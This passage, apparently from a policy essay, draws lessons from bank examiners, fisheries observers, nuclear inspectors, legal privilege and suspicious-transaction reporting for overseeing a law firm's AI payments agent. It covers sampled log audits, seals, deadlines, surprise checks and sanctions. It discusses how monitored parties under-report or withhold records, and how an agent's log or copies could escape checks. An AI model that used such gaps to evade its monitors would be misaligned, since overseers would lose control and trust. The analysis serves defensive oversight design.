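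Officials still disagree about why nobody acted sooner. The 2023 review blamed a slow, consensus-driven approach and, partly, a policy shift after 2018 that made examiners gather more evidence before criticising a bank. The consultancy Starling has since done a new review, commissioned under the Fed's current head of supervision, Michelle Bowman. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), it concludes that supervisors knew or should have known of the main weaknesses by March 2022, and that risk-averse staff and unclear authority caused the delay, not the policy changes. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the review of rewriting history, and had earlier objected to Starling's connections with the official who led supervision when the policy changed.

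The Fed has published only Bowman's outline of the findings. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so it is not yet strong independent evidence. One of Bowman's claims also seems to conflict with the record. In a speech covered in The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, she said that none of the 54 findings since 2019 addressed SVB's core financial risks, but the 2023 list includes six on liquidity and one on interest-rate models. Perhaps she meant that supervisors used these findings to criticise the bank's planning but never told it to reduce the risk, which would be a fair complaint.

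Both reviews agree that SVB's examiners had the information and the power to act, but nobody had to decide by a set date. For the law firm, that matters more than the cause. METR's team at Anthropic can't stop anything, but SVB shows that giving observers that power does little without a deadline. If the firm's observer reports that partners believe the payment limit is £50,000 when it is £100,000, the finding should name the person who has to fix the discrepancy and set a deadline, perhaps five working days away. If it isn't fixed by then, the gateway should drop the limit to £50,000 without the need for a meeting.

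The examiners also failed to keep up with SVB's growth. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, but the hours examiners spent on it fell until it moved into a stricter category in 2021. Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the report of the Fed's inspector general, concluded that supervision had not evolved as the bank grew. SVB took about two years to triple in size, but the law firm could triple its agent's work immediately by changing a setting. The firm should therefore cap the number of tasks per day and raise the cap only after it has added time for review.

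Some of the changes since then are worth copying. The Fed now requires monthly reports in which examiners can raise concerns directly with senior supervisors. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) describes a plan to make one leader accountable for all supervision in each of five regions.

Other changes fit agents badly. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* explains that, at two other US bank regulators, an examiner who hasn't found an actual breach of law can now require a fix only if the weakness could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. Lesser weaknesses become "observations", which the bank may ignore. Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* reports that the Fed has also been reviewing old warnings and dropping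 those that concern procedures. These changes may well stop examiners from burdening banks with trivial demands, but a log with no field for the approver is also a paperwork flaw, and it would look immaterial until after £84,000 had left the account.

### Fisheries observers

Fisheries managers need to know what a boat catches and what it throws back dead, which nobody on shore sees, so many put trained observers on board. In Alaska, many large vessels carry one on every trip. Skippers of smaller boats register each trip at least three days ahead, and a computer randomly selects some trips to carry an observer. If a skipper cancels a selected trip, the system selects the next one, so skippers can't avoid observers by cancelling. These boats pay a share of the value of their catch into a fund, which the government uses to hire the observers, so skippers can't choose friendly ones.

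An auditor of the law firm's sealed log could use the cancellation rule. If the firm says that a session drawn for audit is unavailable, the auditor would open the next two sessions from the same client instead and still list the missing session in the report.

It is hard to measure whether fishing crews behave differently without an observer aboard, because there is no direct record of what they throw overboard on those trips. Researchers instead compare facts recorded for every trip, such as its length and the catch landed. Analysts advising New England's fishery managers compared observed and unobserved trips by the same boats at around the same time, and found that boats tended to make shorter trips and land less fish when they carried an observer. Such differences in behavior could badly distort estimates of how many fish are discarded. Suppose managers observe 100 of 1,000 trips, and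 crews discard 10 fish on each observed trip but 30 on each of the others. Scaling up from the observed trips gives an estimate of 10,000 discarded fish, when the real figure is 28,000.

Fishing crews' own records are less complete than observers' records. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) cites an Australian sardine fishery in which crews reported only 3.6% of the dolphin encirclements and 1.9% of the dolphin deaths that observers recorded over the same period.

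Australia put cameras on fishing boats in July 2015. The cameras record every haul, and analysts on shore compare a random 10% of each boat's hauls with the skipper's logbook and send the skipper the results. Emery and colleagues compared logbooks from the first two years after the cameras were introduced with those from the previous six years. They included only boats that had fished in all eight years, 28 in a tuna fishery and 16 in a shark gillnet fishery, so that boats joining or leaving would not distort the figures.

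| What skippers reported | Six years before cameras | Two years with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Tuna fishery, per 1,000 hooks: | | |
| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish discarded | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Unwanted species discarded | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Turtles caught or injured | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Seabirds caught or injured | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |
| Gillnet fishery, per 1,000 metres of net: | | |
| Dolphins caught or injured | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |
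| Seals and sea lions caught or injured | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |

The first row, for kept fish, barely changes, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Someone checks the kept fish when the boat lands, so skippers already had reason to report them correctly. All the large increases are in things that only the crew could see.

The study had no comparison group of boats without cameras, so part of the increase could be real. But turtles and dolphins breed slowly, and an elevenfold rise in reported dolphins within two years is far more likely to reflect fuller reporting than a real increase. In the gillnet fishery, reported discards of unwanted species didn't rise, but managers had told skippers that they would tolerate incomplete reports of discards at first. In a pilot in Palau, boats with cameras reported no more than boats without them, but nobody audited the logbooks or sent skippers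 feedback. These are comparisons between different fisheries, not experiments, but they suggest that most of the improvement in reporting comes from the audit.

*An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data*, a later comparison by Emery, Noriega and colleagues, still found that camera and logbook records agreed well on kept fish and less well on discards, with large differences between boats.

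Fisheries are the most useful model for routine checks on the law firm's agent. The agent's payments are like landed fish, because an outside party, the bank, also counts them. Refused calls, abandoned attempts and edits to internal memos are like fish discarded at sea. If the runtime writes its own account of these, the firm should treat that account like a vessel's logbook and check it against the gateway's and operating system's records for a random 10% of tasks. That is 20 tasks a day, which would take a person about three hours and 20 minutes, or much less if software matches the records. A fault that recurs in 20 tasks has an 88% chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

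In British Columbia, a boat whose logbook turns out to be unreliable can also be required to accept a review of all its footage or carry an observer at its own expense. The law firm could put a similar penalty in its contract with its software supplier, making the supplier pay for a full comparison whenever the 10% sample reveals missing entries.

Cameras have not replaced people entirely. Australia brought observers back to the gillnet fishery in 2017, mainly to collect biological samples for working out the age of fish. Similarly, the firm will still need a lawyer to read some of the memos.

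### Nuclear inspectors

In 2024 the IAEA, the international agency that checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations. That averages a little over two per location, and the agency has only a few hundred inspectors. For most of the year nobody from the agency is present, so it relies on a routine that lets an inspector vouch for the time in between:

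1. The operator declares what each container holds, and inspectors measure a random sample.
2. They put a seal on the measured containers. One type is a loop of optical fibre. When the inspector closes it, a blade cuts some of the strands at random, and light shone through the rest makes a pattern that nobody can reproduce. The inspector photographs it.
3. Cameras in tamper-proof housings take pictures at set intervals and sign them digitally. The interval is shorter than the time it takes to move a container.
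4. On the next visit, an inspector compares the seal with the photograph and reviews the pictures. If everything matches, there is no need to measure the contents again.

A seal reveals entry but doesn't prevent it, since bolt cutters will open the seal. A hash chain similarly reveals edits to a log. Electronic seals also record when someone opened them, so the inspector knows which hours of video to watch.

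How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly someone could do harm. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, about enough for a bomb, within a month, because turning it into weapon parts could take only weeks. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, the target is a year. By this reasoning, periodic inspection is too slow for the law firm's payments but can catch gradual changes, such as an agent acquiring more permissions than its tasks need.

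Surprise visits help a small staff catch more violations. Suppose a firm would need 30 days to run a forbidden job and clean up afterwards. If the inspector comes on four fixed dates a year, the firm can do the job between visits. If the four dates are random, there is a 29% chance that at least one falls within the 30 days. With 12 random visits, the chance is 64%. At some enrichment plants, inspectors can demand access to the centrifuge halls within two hours.

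These measures all depend on the inspected party's cooperation. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying several inspection measures. It let some of the IAEA's cameras keep running but withheld the recordings, and the next year it removed many of the cameras. The agency withdrew all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 for safety reasons, after military attacks (IAEA, 2025). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but the agency's director general told its board that full inspections had still not resumed (IAEA, 2025). After such a gap, an inspector can count what is in a store but can't find out what happened during the gap. If a customer holds its own recordings, its contract should therefore treat a refusal to hand them over as a failed inspection.

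The bigger difficulty in applying nuclear inspection to AI agents is that model weights can be copied, while uranium can't. If 10 kilograms of uranium disappear from a building, the accounts will be short by 10 kilograms, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. Even with uranium, inspectors can miss what happens at undeclared sites. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked the material it had declared, and the agency later obtained wider rights to visit places that states had not declared. The sealed recorder proposed for disconnected installations uses the nuclear inspection routine, which works well for protecting a log in a locked room but poorly for proving that no other copy of the agent exists.

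### Lawyers and the crime-fraud exception

Legal privilege keeps what clients tell their lawyers confidential, because a client who fears disclosure will leave out awkward facts and get bad advice. But it doesn't cover a client who uses the lawyer to commit a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer doesn't know. English judges established this in 1884, in a case about two men who had consulted a solicitor on how to keep property from a creditor.

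A judge can't tell whether the exception applies without reading the document, but reading it would breach the secrecy that the client may be entitled to. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled that whoever wants the document must first present other, lawfully obtained evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the document may reveal a crime or fraud. This prevents litigants from asking the judge to read everything in the hope of finding something. If the evidence is sufficient, the judge may read the document privately, and the party seeking it receives it only if the exception applies.

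The law firm could use the same two steps for its agent's sealed text. An investigator who suspects a partner of using the agent to break into an opponent's email would show the outside lawyer evidence from outside that text, such as the gateway's record of a connection to the opponent's mail server. The outside lawyer would then open only that task's text and release only the parts about the break-in.

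Alerts from the developer could also count as evidence from elsewhere. A single alert probably shouldn't, since only one in 112 was real under the earlier assumptions, but five on one account would be a reasonable basis for opening a client's file.

Privilege works well as an access rule because it is narrow and because the judge who reads the file has no stake in it. But a judge sees a document only after somebody has found a reason to suspect it, so the firm needs another way to identify suspicious documents. The exception also scales badly, because a judge can read one box of letters in a day but cannot read the 50,000 sessions that the agent produces in a year.

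### Banks' reports of suspicious transactions

Banks owe their customers confidentiality too, but the law requires them to report suspicious transactions without being asked. In the US, a bank normally has 30 days after it detects the suspicious facts to file a report. In it, the bank names the people involved, gives amounts and dates, and explains its suspicion in a few paragraphs. The rest of the customer's file stays at the bank, which keeps the supporting documents for five years in case investigators want them. The bank can't tell the customer about the report, and the customer can't successfully sue the bank for filing it.

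These rules solve a problem with customer-held AI logs, where the alert goes to the customer even if the customer is the wrongdoer. They also expose less unrelated activity than any other model here, because a report about one payment reveals very little about the others.

The difficulty is volume. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Estimates of how many are useful differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

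- The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them about 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports. Among banks that kept track, the median share of reports that led to a follow-up from law enforcement was 4%.
- Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10% of reports further.
- The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated in 2020 that 72% had used reports filed under the same law in their investigations.

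If the 4% applied to all the banks' reports, about one alert in 625 led to a known follow-up. The 4% probably understates how useful the reports are, because the banks pay for the work and so have an interest in a low figure, and because an investigator can find a report useful by searching the database without calling the bank. It is still compatible with the Accountability Office's figure, since most investigators could use the database even if most reports in it went unread.

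Banks file so many suspicious activity reports because regulators punish them for failing to file and hardly ever for filing useless reports. Any law that required developers to report every suspicious agent would invite the same behaviour. A developer that sees only a label would have even less reason to hold back, because it couldn't check the alert first. The duty would work better if it applied to someone who can read the session, if each report had to give a specific reason, and if the recipient told the sender which reports had helped.

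The law firm could copy the UK's consent procedure for suspicious payments. A bank that suspects a payment can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before making it. If the agency doesn't answer within seven working days, the bank can go ahead. If it refuses in time, the bank has to wait up to another 31 days, which a court can extend. The firm's automated observer could similarly hold an odd payment and give a partner until the end of the day to answer. If the partner doesn't answer, a payment to an established supplier could go ahead, as it would in the UK, but a payment to a new account should not.

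English solicitors must report suspected money laundering in some kinds of work, such as buying property for clients. They are exempt if the information reached them in privileged circumstances, unless the person who supplied it intended to further a crime. A firm whose agent does this work has to decide who reads the agent's findings and when they count as suspicion on the firm's part. The agent might mention something odd in a file only in its reasoning, which the firm might delete after 30 days. The safest course is to let the agent flag such findings to the officer who decides whether to report, and to keep a record of each flag.

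### How the five models compare

| | Bank examiners | Fisheries observers and cameras | Nuclear inspectors | Privilege and its exception | Suspicious-transaction reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The party watched can't switch it off | Met; the law compels access | Mostly met; skippers can cancel trips | Met only while the state cooperates | No recorder | Met for customers, not for the bank |
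| Someone reads the record | Met | Met for 10% of hauls | Met at each visit | Only after a challenge | Many reports go unread |
| A gap costs something | Met on paper; slow at SVB | Met in British Columbia | Depends on governments | Courts can penalise destroyed evidence | Met; regulators fine banks |
| It captures what matters | Met at SVB, but too late | Met with cameras and an audit | Met at declared sites | Met for the file in dispute | Partly; depends on what the bank notices |
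| The observer keeps up | No | Yes, by sampling | Yes, with seals | No, beyond a few files | Banks partly; investigators no |
| Harm can come out without the rest | Yes, but the public learns late | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the law firm should copy | Full access, with a deadline for every finding | A random 10% audit with feedback | Seals and surprise visits | Outside evidence first, then a private reading | A short report and a hold on the payment |

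### Sanctions for an agent and its deployer

These professions all rely on people who have something to lose. An examiner can lose a career, a skipper a fishing licence and a solicitor the right to practise. An agent has no income or career to lose, and it didn't spend years qualifying. If the firm withdraws the agent's identifier as a punishment, it can start the same model under a new one within a minute, and the new copy will make the same mistakes. Safeguards that work through fear of losing a licence therefore fail with agents, as do oaths of secrecy.

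An agent's speed weakens slow oversight procedures most. SVB's examiners had 16 months between their liquidity findings and the bank's failure. At 200 payments per working day, the law firm's agent would make about 67,000 payments in that time. A year-long disciplinary hearing suits a solicitor who handles 30 cases, but an agent needs a limit that takes effect automatically.

One advantage of copying is that finding a flaw in one copy of an agent shows that the others probably have it too, whereas a solicitor's theft from a client is little evidence about other solicitors. It therefore makes sense to suspend the whole version, as aviation authorities grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. A repair also reaches every copy at once. The deployer can find the affected copies from the version details in the log, but it also needs an older version to run in their place.

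The deployer can still lose money, customers and permission to operate, so the sanctions that work on professions also work on deployers. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to US authorities after it had left most of its transactions unmonitored for years, and a regulator capped the size of its US retail business. A cap is a particularly good sanction for agents because a firm may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but it would lose most of what it gains from an agent that was limited to 20 tasks a day until an auditor confirmed that the log was complete.

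Deployers may try to blame the software. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a discount, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. If the argument had succeeded, every deployer would have had a reason to let its agents act without supervision.

A fine on a firm may not penalize the people who made the decision. UK banks must name a senior manager for each main area of responsibility, and regulators can fine or ban that manager personally. Law firms in England and Wales already have a compliance officer with comparable duties. The law firm could add the payments agent to that officer's written responsibilities, along with the authority to switch it off.

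None of this works against a deployer who is anonymous or has no money, but counterparties can protect themselves by demanding a deposit. For example, a document company negotiating with an unknown agent could ask for £5,000 in advance and keep it if the agent breaks the terms.
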